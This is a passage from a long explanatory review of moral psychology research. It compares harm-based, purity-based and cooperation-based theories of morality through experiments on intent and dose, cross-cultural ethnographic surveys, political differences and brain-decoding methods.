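Another answer is that if covering a mixed set of wrongs disqualifies purity, it should also raise doubts about perceived harm. Haidt, Graham and Ditto complained in their SPSP post that Gray's group defines harm so broadly that it covers damage to persons, groups, institutions and even spiritual things. Gray replies that all harms share one structure, in which an agent damages a patient. That gives harm a unity that purity lacks, as long as people really picture a patient in each case and don't just use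 the word "harm" for whatever they condemn.

The incoherence argument also doesn't establish monism. If purity is a bundle of unrelated concerns about God, food, sex and tidiness, Haidt would have to take it off his list of foundations. But people might still condemn some acts in these areas for reasons other than harm, and a pluralist could replace purity with several foundations. To defend monism, Gray has to show that each of these concerns depends on perceived harm.

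### What an experiment would need

To separate the accounts, researchers would have to vary perceived harm and perceived impurity independently, before participants judge the act. Familiar taboos are poorly suited to this because people condemned them long ago and have had years to think of possible victims.

Researchers could invent an act instead. Suppose participants read about villagers who eat a fungus. Half the participants learn that it grows on trees, and the other half that it grows on human remains. Within each group, half learn that picking it ruins the neighbours' crops, and the other half that it does not. A pluralist expects participants to condemn eating the fungus that grows on human remains even when picking it does not harm the crops.

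A dyadic theorist could expect that too, because such a fungus suggests disease, grieving relatives and offended spirits. The researchers would therefore need to measure harm broadly, by asking about bodies, souls, families and the village. Their questions should use words that do not already mean "wrong". They should ask some participants about harm before asking for a verdict, and others afterwards. If harm ratings are higher after a verdict, completion is probably inflating them. Equally high ratings in both groups would be less informative, because people can silently reach a verdict before anyone asks for it.

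The last step would be to remove the perceived harm and see whether participants still condemn the villagers. Participants would need convincing evidence, because Royzman's results show that a reassuring sentence is not enough. The evidence could describe how the villagers sterilise the fungus and how the dead had asked for this treatment. The researchers would have to check that participants believed it, and could then ask for a new verdict immediately and again some weeks later. Schein and Gray predict that condemnation without perceived harm will be rare and unstable, so it should fade over those weeks in nearly everyone who accepts the evidence. A pluralist expects many of them to go on condemning the villagers. Both sides would have to agree on the list of possible harms beforehand, or a dyadic theorist could attribute lasting condemnation to a victim nobody had asked about.

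## Experiments on whether harm and purity are judged by different rules

Psychologists can also compare harm and purity without settling whether people see hidden victims in impure acts. They make the same change to a harmful act and an impure one, then check whether people's judgments shift by the same amount. The shifts should match if one mechanism treats both acts alike, but may well differ if each domain has its own mechanism. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, compare this method to research on memory, where a change of typeface affects implicit memory differently from explicit memory. Moral psychologists have most often studied the effect of changing whether the person acted on purpose.

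### Accidental poisoning and accidental incest

An anthropologist had told Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe that in some cultures, people who break a purity rule unknowingly still count as impure and immoral. In *When ignorance is no excuse* (2011), they tested whether Western adults think the same way. In their first experiment, 241 people each judged one story on a scale from 1 to 7. The stories were about poisoning someone or triggering someone's allergy, sleeping with a sibling or parent, and consuming dog meat or urine. Half the participants read that the person acted knowingly, and the rest that the person acted unknowingly.

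| Act | On purpose | By accident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 6.68 | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| Incest | 6.03 | 4.24 | 1.79 |
| Consuming something taboo | 6.29 | 5.28 | 1.01 |

Ignorance almost fully excused people who had poisoned someone, but it did much less to excuse people who had slept with a relative. Guilty intentions also mattered less for incest. In a later experiment, participants judged failed attempts at incest less harshly than failed attempts to harm someone.

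Young and Saxe checked some other explanations. Participants found accidental incest and accidental poisoning equally upsetting, and thought the two people had equally little control, knowledge and intent. But none of those questions was about carelessness. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when intentions matter, cites evidence that people condemn accidents partly because they think the person should have been more careful. Participants may have thought that people should find out whom they are sleeping with.

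The basic result is easy to reproduce. Sweetman and Newman repeated one of the experiments with 383 people, after registering their plan, and found a somewhat larger effect than the original. FORRT's *When ignorance is no excuse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication by Gilad Feldman's thesis students of four of the other experiments. But repeating an experiment with the same stories cannot show whether those stories compared harm and purity fairly.

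### Whether the impure acts were just weird

Kurt Gray and Jonathan Keeney (2015) argued that harm and purity are not judged by different rules. They found that the impure acts in this literature were both weirder and less severe than the harmful ones. For example, few people have heard of anyone washing their mouth out with urine, while poisoning a colleague's coffee is a familiar kind of crime. Gray and Keeney studied judgments of character, and found that an act's weirdness predicted these better than its domain did. But their objection also applies to the experiments on intent, where differences between harm and purity could likewise be due to weirdness or severity.

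Severity can't explain much of Young and Saxe's result, because participants condemned the intentional acts about equally and the large gap appeared only for accidents. Weirdness is a stronger alternative explanation. Sweetman and Newman suggest that a bizarre act may distract readers so much that they fail to allow for the innocent intention. In that case, people could judge harmful and impure acts with a single mechanism, but less thoroughly when the act is strange.

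Jesse Graham replied to Gray and Keeney in the comment *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment*. *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm* (Rottman and Young, 2019) cites him to support treating atypicality as a feature of purity, since people often find an act impure because it seems unnatural. If atypicality is such a feature, a researcher who makes an impure act less weird also makes it less impure.

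That is a reasonable defence of the stories, but it leaves open whether impurity or weirdness reduces the effect of intent. Researchers could test this without any impure acts, because harmful acts can be weird too. They might compare judgments of someone who accidentally injures a neighbour with a ladder and someone who does so with a frozen fish. If ignorance excuses both equally, weirdness is probably not the explanation.

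### Acts against oneself

The impure acts also tended to affect only the person who did them, whereas the harmful acts hurt someone else. In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) separated the type of act from whom it affected by adding stories about people who hurt themselves and people who defile others. Across the 331 participants analysed, intent shifted judgments by 2.1 points for harmful acts and 0.8 for impure ones. It also shifted them by 2.0 points for acts against others and 0.9 for acts against oneself, and neither difference depended on the other.

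So purity still had an effect after the researchers accounted for the target, but the target had an effect about as large. This weakens the case for treating a weak effect of intent as the signature of a purity module, since intent also has a weak effect on judgments of acts against oneself, even harmful ones. Chakroff and colleagues doubt that domains are discrete kinds. They suggest that people combine several independent features of an event, and that domains look like sharp categories partly because researchers have compared extreme examples such as murder and incest.

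Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, then asked how wrong people think it is to harm or defile themselves. In their first study, participants imagined that they and a friend each had to put a hand in a different bucket, one holding painfully hot water and the other a stranger's sterile urine. Participants rated choosing the urine for themselves as more wrong (4.37 out of 7) than choosing the hot water (3.31). When they rated the choices for the friend, the difference was not significant. However, choosing the urine for oneself also meant leaving the friend with the hot water.

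The later studies avoided this problem and found similar results. In the third, 393 participants gave defiling oneself an average wrongness rating of 3.93 and hurting oneself 3.05. For acts against someone else, harm averaged 5.83 and impurity 5.53, but this difference was not reliable.

These results are a problem for Gray, because participants rated the acts of self-harm as at least as harmful as the acts of self-defilement, but less wrong. He could object, as he could to Piazza's study, that Dungan and colleagues asked only about pain and suffering. This objection might apply to one of their impure acts, selling a soul to the devil, but hardly to others, such as smearing cat excrement on an arm.

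### Matched acts and a smaller effect

A more direct way to address Gray and Keeney's objection is to write pairs of acts that differ as little as possible except in domain. Parkinson and Byrne (2017) used such pairs, including one in which someone pours a glass of either poisonous horse medicine or horse urine. They found no significant difference between the domains in the effect of intent, but they had only 22 participants.

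Tom Kupfer, Yoel Inbar and Joshua Tybur (2020) ran a larger experiment with 237 participants and 14 scenarios, in which every act affected other people. In one scenario, someone about to leave a full lift either farts or presses the buttons for all the floors, on purpose or by accident. Intent shifted judgments of the harmful acts by 0.51 points more than judgments of the impure ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.079). The researchers concluded that intent matters equally in both domains.

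In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, a manuscript posted in 2026, Sweetman and McManus argue that the experiment could not support that conclusion. Scenarios are a sample, just as participants are. To draw conclusions about impure acts in general, rather than about particular ones such as farting in a lift, researchers need enough scenarios to keep a few odd ones from determining the result. Sweetman and McManus simulated the experiment and found that with 14 scenarios it had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect, defined as 0.2 standard deviations. Adding participants beyond about 250 made no difference.

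They therefore wrote 56 more scenarios in the same style, tested all 70 on 234 people, and analysed the responses of 226. The difference in the effect of intent was 0.49 points, almost exactly what Kupfer and his co-authors had found, but this time it was clearly significant. It equalled 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.41.

Most of these experiments used seven-point scales, so their results can be compared. The table shows how many points intent shifted people's judgments. Partial η² is the share of variation in the ratings that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects, and *d* is a difference measured in standard deviations.

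| Experiment | Shift for harmful acts | Shift for impure acts | Impure as a share of harmful | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, incest | 4.6 | 1.8 | 39% | partial η² = 0.15 |
| Young and Saxe, taboo substances | 4.6 | 1.0 | 22% | partial η² = 0.23 |
| Young and Saxe, incest in the third person | 3.9 | 1.8 | 46% | partial η² = 0.07 |
| Chakroff and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.8 | 38% | partial η² = 0.04 |
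| Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur | 2.9 | 2.3 | 82% | not significant |
| Sweetman and McManus | 2.4 | 1.9 | 79% | *d* = 0.27 |

Sweetman and Newman obtained a partial η² of 0.11 with Young and Saxe's stories. The last row uses the overall effect of intent that Sweetman and McManus report (2.14 points) and the difference between domains. They also report coefficients of 1.07 and 0.92 for the two domains, which must be a mistake because these should average 2.14.

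In the early experiments, an innocent intention softened people's judgments of impure acts less than half as much as their judgments of harmful ones. With matched acts, the effect for impure acts was about four-fifths of the effect for harmful ones. Most of the original difference therefore seems to have come from the choice of stories. The matched acts were milder, more ordinary and always directed at others, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

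Weirdness could still explain the remaining difference, since participants rated the impure acts 0.72 points weirder than the harmful ones. When Sweetman and McManus adjusted for this, the difference hardly changed (0.26 standard deviations). The adjustment is imperfect, because acts also seemed 1.68 points weirder when done on purpose. Perceived harm is an unlikely explanation, because participants rated the two kinds of act as equally harmful.

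Sweetman and McManus also question how psychologists usually analyse such ratings. The standard method assumes that the step from 0 to 1 means as much as the step from 5 to 6, and it copes badly when many answers fall at the ends of the scale, as they did in both experiments. An ordinal model assumes only that higher ratings mean more wrong. It gave a difference of 0.39 in the new data and 0.48 in the data from Kupfer and his co-authors. (These figures are in standard deviations of an underlying scale, so they aren't directly comparable with 0.27.)

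The older result is barely significant by the second figure, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.94, and a Bayesian analysis of the same data was indecisive. Sweetman and McManus also had not planned the ordinal analysis. Their own experiment is stronger evidence, because the planned analysis found the effect as well. The version of the manuscript on the website of Boston College's Morality Lab lists no journal, so it may not have passed peer review yet.

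A pluralist could object that these acts are a poor test of purity. Farting in a lift is rude, but few people would call it degrading in the way that incest is. Purity also covers sacrilege and cannibalism, and it might look much more distinctive if researchers could find equally serious and strange harms to compare with these acts.

### A drop and a teaspoon

Rottman and Young varied the amount of a wrong rather than the intention behind it. Contamination seems to be all-or-nothing, since one hair can ruin a bowl of soup. They predicted that people would judge impurity the same way, and so would care less about the amount of impurity than about the amount of harm.

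In three studies with 426 adults, they used the same amounts for both domains. Linda pushes a thumbtack one millimetre or one centimetre into a classmate's back, for example, while Alice eats a piece of her neighbour's corpse that is one millimetre or one centimetre thick. Participants rated the acts from 0 to 100:

| Study | Participants | Effect of a larger dose of harm | Effect of a larger dose of impurity |
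|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 3, with very small amounts | 168 | 9.4 points | 4.4 points |

This result helps to explain the findings about intent. A larger dose mattered less for impurity than for harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people discounted intentions in impurity cases because they focused on outcomes.

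But equal physical amounts aren't always morally equal. A thumbtack pushed in a centimetre hurts far more than one pushed in a millimetre, while a slightly thicker slice of the neighbour's flesh doesn't do much more to the corpse or to Alice. The amount also matters little for some harms. If a single drop of a poison is fatal, people would probably condemn a murderer equally for using one drop or a teaspoon, and nobody would conclude that this murder belongs to a separate domain.

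Rottman and Young matched the acts for severity but deliberately did not match them for weirdness, which they regard as part of purity. They also note that dose did slightly affect judgments of impurity, so harm and purity may differ only in degree.

### Two modules or one adjustable system

In Sweetman and McManus's experiment, a guilty intention added about 2.4 points to the judged wrongness of a harmful act and 1.9 to that of an impure one. Suppose people judge wrongness by adding the badness of the act to the guilt of the intention, with some weight on the intention. Separate harm and purity modules could each have their own weight, or a single system could judge every act and give intention slightly less weight when the act is impure. Both predict the same averages, so Sweetman and McManus say their result fits either, though they think it rules out modules in Fodor's strong sense.

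Kupfer and colleagues give reasons to take the second possibility seriously. They propose that people use information about intentions when it is worth the mental effort and social risk, and weigh it differently from case to case. In one study they cite, strongly partisan Americans made less allowance for an accident when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. In other studies, people distracted by a second task could still tell that a harm was accidental, but they condemned it more harshly. Researchers don't infer from the partisan result that people have separate modules for judging allies and opponents. A difference between harm and purity could likewise come from a single flexible system.

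The evidence so far is also one-sided, since intent and dose both matter less for impurity than for harm. A single system that responded more crudely to strange or disgusting acts would produce both results. Pluralists would have a better case if they found something that mattered more for impurity than for harm, and physical contact is one candidate. People might condemn someone who handles a corpse with bare hands more than someone who wears gloves, but judge a poisoner about the same with or without gloves.

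Even that would not be decisive, because one system could also give contact a different weight in each domain. Sweetman and McManus recommend building exact models of both possibilities, including models for inferring how people reach a decision from how quickly they answer.

Researchers could also change the weight people give to intent in one domain and see whether it changes in the other. Participants could practise judging dozens of accidental injuries, with feedback that rewarded them for making fewer allowances for lack of intent. They would then judge an accidental insult and an accidental case of incest, without feedback. They should become stricter about both if one system sets the weight for everything, but only about the insult if purity has its own mechanism. The insult is necessary because people might fail to apply the training to anything new. The researchers would also have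 to check that the training had not just made participants see everyone in the new stories as more careless.

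## Comparisons across societies and political camps

Many of the experiments on harm and purity used Western participants, so they cannot show whether people elsewhere moralise the same things. For centuries, anthropologists have recorded what other societies praise and condemn, and Curry and Gray both say these records support their theories.

### Sixty societies and one exception

Curry predicts that no society will regard any of his seven kinds of cooperation as bad. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* using the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies in which anthropologists have indexed each paragraph by topic. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, designed to limit how much the societies had inherited or borrowed customs from each other. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least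 one ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language.

The researchers collected 2,519 paragraphs indexed under ethics, 1,605 indexed under norms, and 1,737 found with other headings and keywords. Removing duplicates left 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest published in 1704. Two of the researchers read each paragraph and decided whether it showed that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A paragraph counted as praise if it called a behaviour virtuous or a duty, called its opposite wrong, or merely mentioned a phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights".

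A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then went through the 1,426 paragraphs that had seemed relevant. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.58 overall and 0.75 for property, but only 0.14 for fairness, because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fairness, while Curry's team wanted only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute. The coders sometimes disagreed about whether a passage showed any praise or blame, but when they agreed that it did, they also agreed on which. They discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

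The 761 paragraphs contained 962 judgments of the seven behaviours, and 961 of these were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. In seven other passages, the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

Curry and colleagues explain the exception as one cooperative value, the display of strength, overriding another. Their theory allows for such cases because it holds that people condemn cooperation only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves are loyal to each other while robbing a bank. The result hardly depends on this rule, since there was only one exception in 962 cases, though a critic might worry that the rule could explain away any counterexample.

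The uniformity may have more to do with how ethnographers write. One might approvingly describe a chief's favours to his cousins as "family loyalty", while another might call them nepotism. Word choice cannot explain all the results, because in many passages ethnographers report local opinion directly. The Amhara of Ethiopia, for instance, regarded neglect of kinship duties as shameful and a sign of an evil character.

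The evidence is also much stronger for some rules than for others. The researchers found praise for respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, but praise for dividing disputed resources in only nine. If 28 percent of all societies condemned such division, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 5 percent of the time, since 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Nine favourable societies therefore cannot rule out a fairly large minority that disagrees. For property, the same calculation with 54 societies gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the share that condemns respecting it.

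The other societies may still have held the values that the researchers did not find. The researchers found all seven among the Libyan Bedouin but only one among the Somali, and they tended to find more values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive (a correlation of 0.43). The ethnographers had not set out to test Curry's theory, and many of them probably never wrote down how people settled a boundary dispute.

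### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words. With help from five colleagues, they wrote lists of words for each of the seven virtues and the seven corresponding vices, then expanded the lists with a database of related words. The property list includes "birthright", for example, and the list of family vices includes "deadbeat dad". They counted these words in 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, about 1.6 million words in total.

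The proportions of moral words differed only slightly between regions and between ways of making a living, such as farming and herding. To estimate how many societies held each value, the researchers worked out how well the counts predicted the earlier coding by hand:

| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word counts, same 60 | Word counts, 196 other societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
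| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

(The hand coders counted only bravery as heroism, while the word lists also covered generosity.)

The word counts matched the hand coding about 80 percent of the time, but agreement beyond chance was low for all seven values, with kappas between 0.08 and 0.25. Of the 2,436 paragraphs that the researchers could compare, the hand coders had found family values in 138. The word counts picked out 110 of these, but also 469 paragraphs in which the coders had found none, so about four out of five of the paragraphs they picked out were false alarms. Answering "no family values" every time would have been right for 94 percent of the paragraphs.

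Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method exaggerates how common the values are. They argue that it does so about equally in all the societies, so the values are probably about as common in the 196 new ones as in the original 60. This is plausible, because the proportions of moral words were similar in the two groups, but somebody would have to read the new paragraphs to confirm it.

A more serious limitation is that word counts cannot distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" would get the same score. The study therefore supports the claim that people around the world care about these seven topics, but it does not repeat the test that produced 961 favourable judgments out of 962.

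The researchers also read some of the paragraphs and found more apparent exceptions. A Bedouin could be proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and the Pashtun encouraged children to steal as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues say that such cases seem to involve competition between the seven values. That explanation fits the Bedouin raider, who shows courage, but it fits the !Kung of southern Africa less well. According to one ethnographer, they attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of aggressive masculinity, and make heroes of healers. The passage contains no evidence that they condemn courage, so it doesn't refute Curry's prediction, but it suggests that a society can manage without one of the seven values, at least in the form of admiration for fighters.

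### What else people moralise

Finding that every society praises cooperation does not show that societies moralise nothing else. Similarly, everybody might enjoy sweet food and also enjoy food for other qualities.

The psychologist Paul Bloom made this objection in a comment published with the 60-society study. He pointed out that people care greatly about what happens to the bodies of the dead, and that no culture is indifferent to all sexual conduct. He thinks it hardly plausible that people who are outraged that a man has had sex with a pig object to him as a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added the prohibition on killing cows in India and the widespread opposition to selling kidneys, which prevents exchanges that would benefit both sides. The philosopher David Wong mentioned Confucian rituals, which people admire partly for how gracefully they are performed. The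 review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises Curry's theory for neglecting disgust.

Curry and colleagues reply that many of these rules may be about cooperation after all. They suggest that Hindus may protect cows as members of the family, as symbols of the group, as signs of wealth, or out of gratitude for what cows provide. They also suggest that people may despise masturbation and bestiality in men because these imply an inability to attract a mate, and so are failures of display, like cowardice. They add that people may moralise the disposal of corpses because it can endanger public health.

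These are reasonable hypotheses, but the comparison of 60 societies did not test any of them. With seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, a theorist can probably find a link to almost any rule. The four explanations of why Hindus protect cows also lead to different predictions. If the reason is gratitude, for example, Hindus should care less about a cow that has never given milk or pulled a plough.

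The study could not measure how much of morality lies outside the theory, because the coders looked only for the seven behaviours. Curry and his colleagues mention finding other moral concerns in the passages, including honesty, laziness, chastity, hospitality, and what gods and ancestors expect, but they did not count them. For a fairer estimate, coders would first have to list everything the passages praise or condemn, and then check how much of it the seven domains cover.

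*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories represent the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies, and tries to identify moral categories from lists of acts that were believed to bring divine punishment. The people who compiled these lists were not working from a theory of seven kinds of cooperation or five foundations. But the lists have their own bias, since they leave out wrongs that people expected to settle without the gods.

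### Harm in the ethnographic record

Gray and Pratt read ethnographies as evidence that people across cultures share a concern with harm. The best support comes from the reasons people give for unfamiliar rules. Shweder's Brahman informants, for example, explained their rule about chicken by what would happen to a dead father's soul.

The passages in Curry's study also fit Gray's theory fairly well. A thief, a deserter and a neglectful parent all fail to cooperate, but they also leave someone worse off. The 961 favourable judgments are therefore weak evidence of whether people condemn these acts as uncooperative or as harmful.

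The two theories differ more clearly about harm that serves cooperation or has nothing to do with it. Curry and his colleagues deny that harm is a moral domain of its own, in reply to Bloom, who thinks that hitting people is a basic moral wrong everywhere. They predict that people will condemn an unprovoked attack, approve of punishment and self-defence, and treat harm in a zero-sum contest as morally neutral.

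The Bedouin cattle raid is close to this last case. The raiders take the cattle intentionally and the owners suffer, but the raiders' own people admire them. Curry can say that a raid on an enemy is a contest between groups, outside the cooperation each group expects from its members. Gray can say that a raid breaks no norm among the raiders, or that they do not see their enemies as vulnerable. The claim about vulnerability would need separate evidence to be convincing, such as how the raiders talk about the families who lose their herds.

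Gray also relies on informants' explanations, which may only be after-the-fact justifications, like the answers people give when an interviewer asks about Julie and Mark. The Brahmans' explanation is stronger evidence than most because it draws on wider beliefs about death that they hold independently of the rule about chicken. A brief remark that breaking some taboo "brings misfortune" would be much weaker evidence.

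### Liberals, conservatives and the five foundations

Political camps within one country are easier to compare, since researchers can ask their members the same questions in the same language. In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that liberals put much more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives valued all five foundations more evenly. They found this pattern in what people considered relevant to right and wrong, which moral statements they agreed with, how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, and the language of sermons in liberal and conservative churches.

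Haidt took this to mean that many liberals fail to recognise some conservative concerns as moral. If he is right, a liberal who hears a conservative argue against flag burning may look for a victim, find none, and conclude that the conservative is merely intolerant. Conservatives have less trouble understanding liberal arguments because they also value care and fairness.

A meta-analysis by Kivikangas and colleagues (2021) combined 89 samples totaling about 34,000 participants, and separately examined about 193,000 visitors to YourMorals.org, the website where Haidt and his collaborators gather much of their data. It confirmed the general pattern, but the gaps were smaller in the independent samples than on the website, perhaps because the website attracts people who are strongly interested in politics. The links between foundations and politics also varied between countries, and between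 Black and White respondents.

The camps can overlap a lot despite average differences of this kind. If conservatism correlated at 0.3 with concern for purity, the more conservative of two randomly chosen people would care more about purity only about 60 percent of the time. Such differences don't divide people into two populations with different sets of moral foundations.

The pattern also doesn't show that people's foundations determine their politics. Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith argued for the opposite direction in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), using two panel studies, which question the same people more than once, and a nationally representative survey. Panel studies let researchers test both directions with a pair of equations:

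foundations later = a × foundations earlier + b × ideology earlier

ideology later = c × ideology earlier + d × foundations earlier

At least for a foundation that conservatives value more, *d* should be above zero if moral foundations shape ideology, and *b* should be above zero if ideology shapes foundations. Hatemi and his colleagues found consistent evidence that ideology predicted people's foundations.

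This method is sensitive to differences in how well researchers measure the two things. Imagine that nobody's foundations or ideology ever change, so neither can be influencing the other during the study. A particular foundation correlates at 0.5 with ideology, and the researchers measure ideology perfectly. But their questionnaire for the foundation is noisy, so people's scores correlate at only 0.6 from one occasion to the next. The measured foundation then correlates with ideology at 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39, and the regression gives:

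b = (0.39 − 0.6 × 0.39) / (1 − 0.39²) = 0.18

*d* is exactly zero, because earlier ideology predicts later ideology perfectly. Ideology seems to shape the foundation, although it has no effect on it, because a person's ideology helps correct for the noise in their earlier foundation score. Parts of the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire were so unreliable that panel studies need to correct for this noise before they can establish the direction of influence.

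Even if Hatemi and his colleagues are right, moral foundations theory could survive. Its central claims allow culture to shape the foundations, and a political party is part of a person's culture. But Haidt could no longer use the theory to explain why people become liberal or conservative, which is one of its important uses. The political gaps would also be weaker evidence for pluralism, because each camp might teach its members which moral statements to endorse.

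### Whom each camp sees as vulnerable

Gray's group offers another explanation, in which liberals and conservatives share a concern about harm but disagree about who is easily harmed. Womick and colleagues call these beliefs assumptions of vulnerability. They measured how far people saw various targets as especially vulnerable to victimization, harm and mistreatment, and found that the targets formed four clusters:

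- the Environment
- the Othered
- the Powerful
- the Divine

Womick and his colleagues connect these clusters to disputes about immigration, policing, racism and religion. Two people can watch the same violent arrest and disagree about who is in danger, because one thinks police officers could be killed on any shift and the other thinks they are almost invulnerable. The Divine cluster fits Schein and Gray's idea that people can treat something sacred as a potential victim.

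According to Womick and his colleagues, liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives see smaller differences between groups and think of vulnerability as belonging to individuals. In an invented example, a liberal might rate the vulnerability of immigrants at 85 out of 100 and that of company directors at 15, while a conservative might rate them at 55 and 45. Both think immigrants are more vulnerable, but the liberal sees an enormous difference that calls for special protection, while the conservative may see a reason to treat everyone alike.

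Across twelve studies, people's assumptions about who is vulnerable to harm predicted their moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour. These assumptions also accounted for the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did.

These findings improve on much of the earlier evidence for the dyadic theory. A question about how vulnerable immigrants are doesn't mention any particular act, so it measures perceived harm at least partly independently of the moral judgment researchers want to explain.

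The comparison with moral foundations may not have been fair, though, because a belief about immigrants is closer to a judgment about immigration than a general belief in loyalty or chastity is. A pluralist could ask for foundations to be measured at the same level of detail, such as how much loyalty people think they owe to fellow citizens compared with immigrants. If beliefs about vulnerability still predicted judgments better, Gray would have a stronger case against Haidt.

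Explaining the link between ideology and judgment also raises the problem of causal direction that affected the studies of disgust. People might adopt their political side's assumptions about what is vulnerable along with its moral judgments. For example, a new member of an environmental party constantly hears about threatened rivers and forests, and may come to see them as more vulnerable after deciding to support the party.

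Womick and his colleagues partly answered this by experimentally changing people's assumptions about vulnerability, which changed their moral evaluations. This is good evidence that such assumptions can influence judgment, as Haidt would also expect. Womick and his colleagues go further and conclude that moral disagreement reflects different understandings of harm, "not different foundations". To support that, they would also need to show that changing people's sense of loyalty or purity has no effect on their moral evaluations when their assumptions about vulnerability stay the same.

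### Harm as an argument

People's stated concern about harm can also follow from a position they already hold. *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes seven studies of this by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, with 3,431 participants in the United States, on abortion and the decriminalisation of sex work.

In the first study, participants explained their views on sex work in their own words. Supporters of decriminalisation relied most on fairness and opponents emphasised purity, but both sides often mentioned harm. When the researchers asked other participants directly, both sides said harm was very important to their position. Yet participants' general concern about harm, as measured by the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, did not predict their attitudes to sex work, whereas concern for fairness predicted support and concern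 for purity predicted opposition. The results for abortion were similar.

A pluralist can reasonably take this as evidence that fairness and purity matter more to these views than people admit. But it doesn't count much against Gray, because the questionnaire measures how much someone cares about suffering in general. Two women might care equally about the safety of sex workers, but one expects decriminalisation to let sex workers report violent clients to the police, while the other expects it to attract more traffickers. Their opposite views would both depend on harm, although their scores on care would be identical. To test Gray's theory, the researchers would have had to ask participants whom they expected the policy to hurt, and how badly.

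The next experiments are harder to reconcile with Gray's theory. Participants read claims that decriminalising sex work would either increase or decrease harm, then rated how important harm was to their position. Opponents rated harm as highly important after reading that decriminalisation would increase it. When they read that it would decrease harm, they rated harm as less important and emphasised other concerns, such as fairness or purity.

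Some opponents may not have believed the reassuring claims, just as many participants did not believe that Julie and Mark would be unharmed. But someone who opposed sex work because it endangered women, and who thought the new claims were false, would have had no reason to say that harm mattered less. The change suggests that at least some participants chose reasons to suit their position.

This weakens the evidence for both theories, because people's answers about what matters morally may depend on which argument is most useful at the moment. Gray cannot assume that harm causes a political judgment just because people on both sides mention it. Pluralists cannot safely treat fairness and purity as the real causes either, since participants turned to these concerns when harm no longer supported their side.

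The last two studies suggest why people so often argue from harm. Democrats and Republicans both judged that arguments about harm would persuade their political opponents better than arguments about fairness or purity. A conservative campaigner who objects to sex work as degrading therefore has a practical reason to talk about violence and exploitation when addressing liberals. If many people make that choice, arguments about harm will dominate public debate even when other concerns led them to their views.

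## Measurements inside brains and language models

People sometimes choose moral arguments for their effect on an audience, so their stated reasons may not reflect how they reach a verdict. Several research groups have looked for other evidence in brain activity. Similar methods work on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict human-written text.

### How decoding works

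Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into many thousands of small cubes (voxels) and records the signal from each. The simplest analysis compares a region's average activity in two conditions.

Decoding uses the whole pattern of numbers. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into categories, on scans labelled with the moral domain each participant was judging. They then test whether it can identify the domain in scans it was not trained on. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* compares this to research on vision. Pictures of houses and faces activate the same region, but the pattern within it shows which one a person is looking at.

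Here is an invented example with only two voxels:

| Act | Voxel A | Voxel B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild harm | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Serious harm | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Mild impurity | 2 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| Serious impurity | 4 | 6 | −2 | 10 |

Average activity is 4 for both domains, so comparing averages would show no difference. A classifier could still tell the domains apart every time, because voxel A is more active for harm and voxel B is more active for impurity.

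But successful decoding does not show that each domain has its own mechanism. Suppose the brain works out how wrong an act is by adding A and B. A single process would then treat harm and impurity identically, without using the difference that the classifier relies on.

A classifier can also use differences unrelated to morality. For example, stories about impurity probably mention sex and food more often than stories about cheating do. In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with pictures. A network that classified the pictures' moral content scored only slightly higher than one that used object features (0.274 against 0.236).

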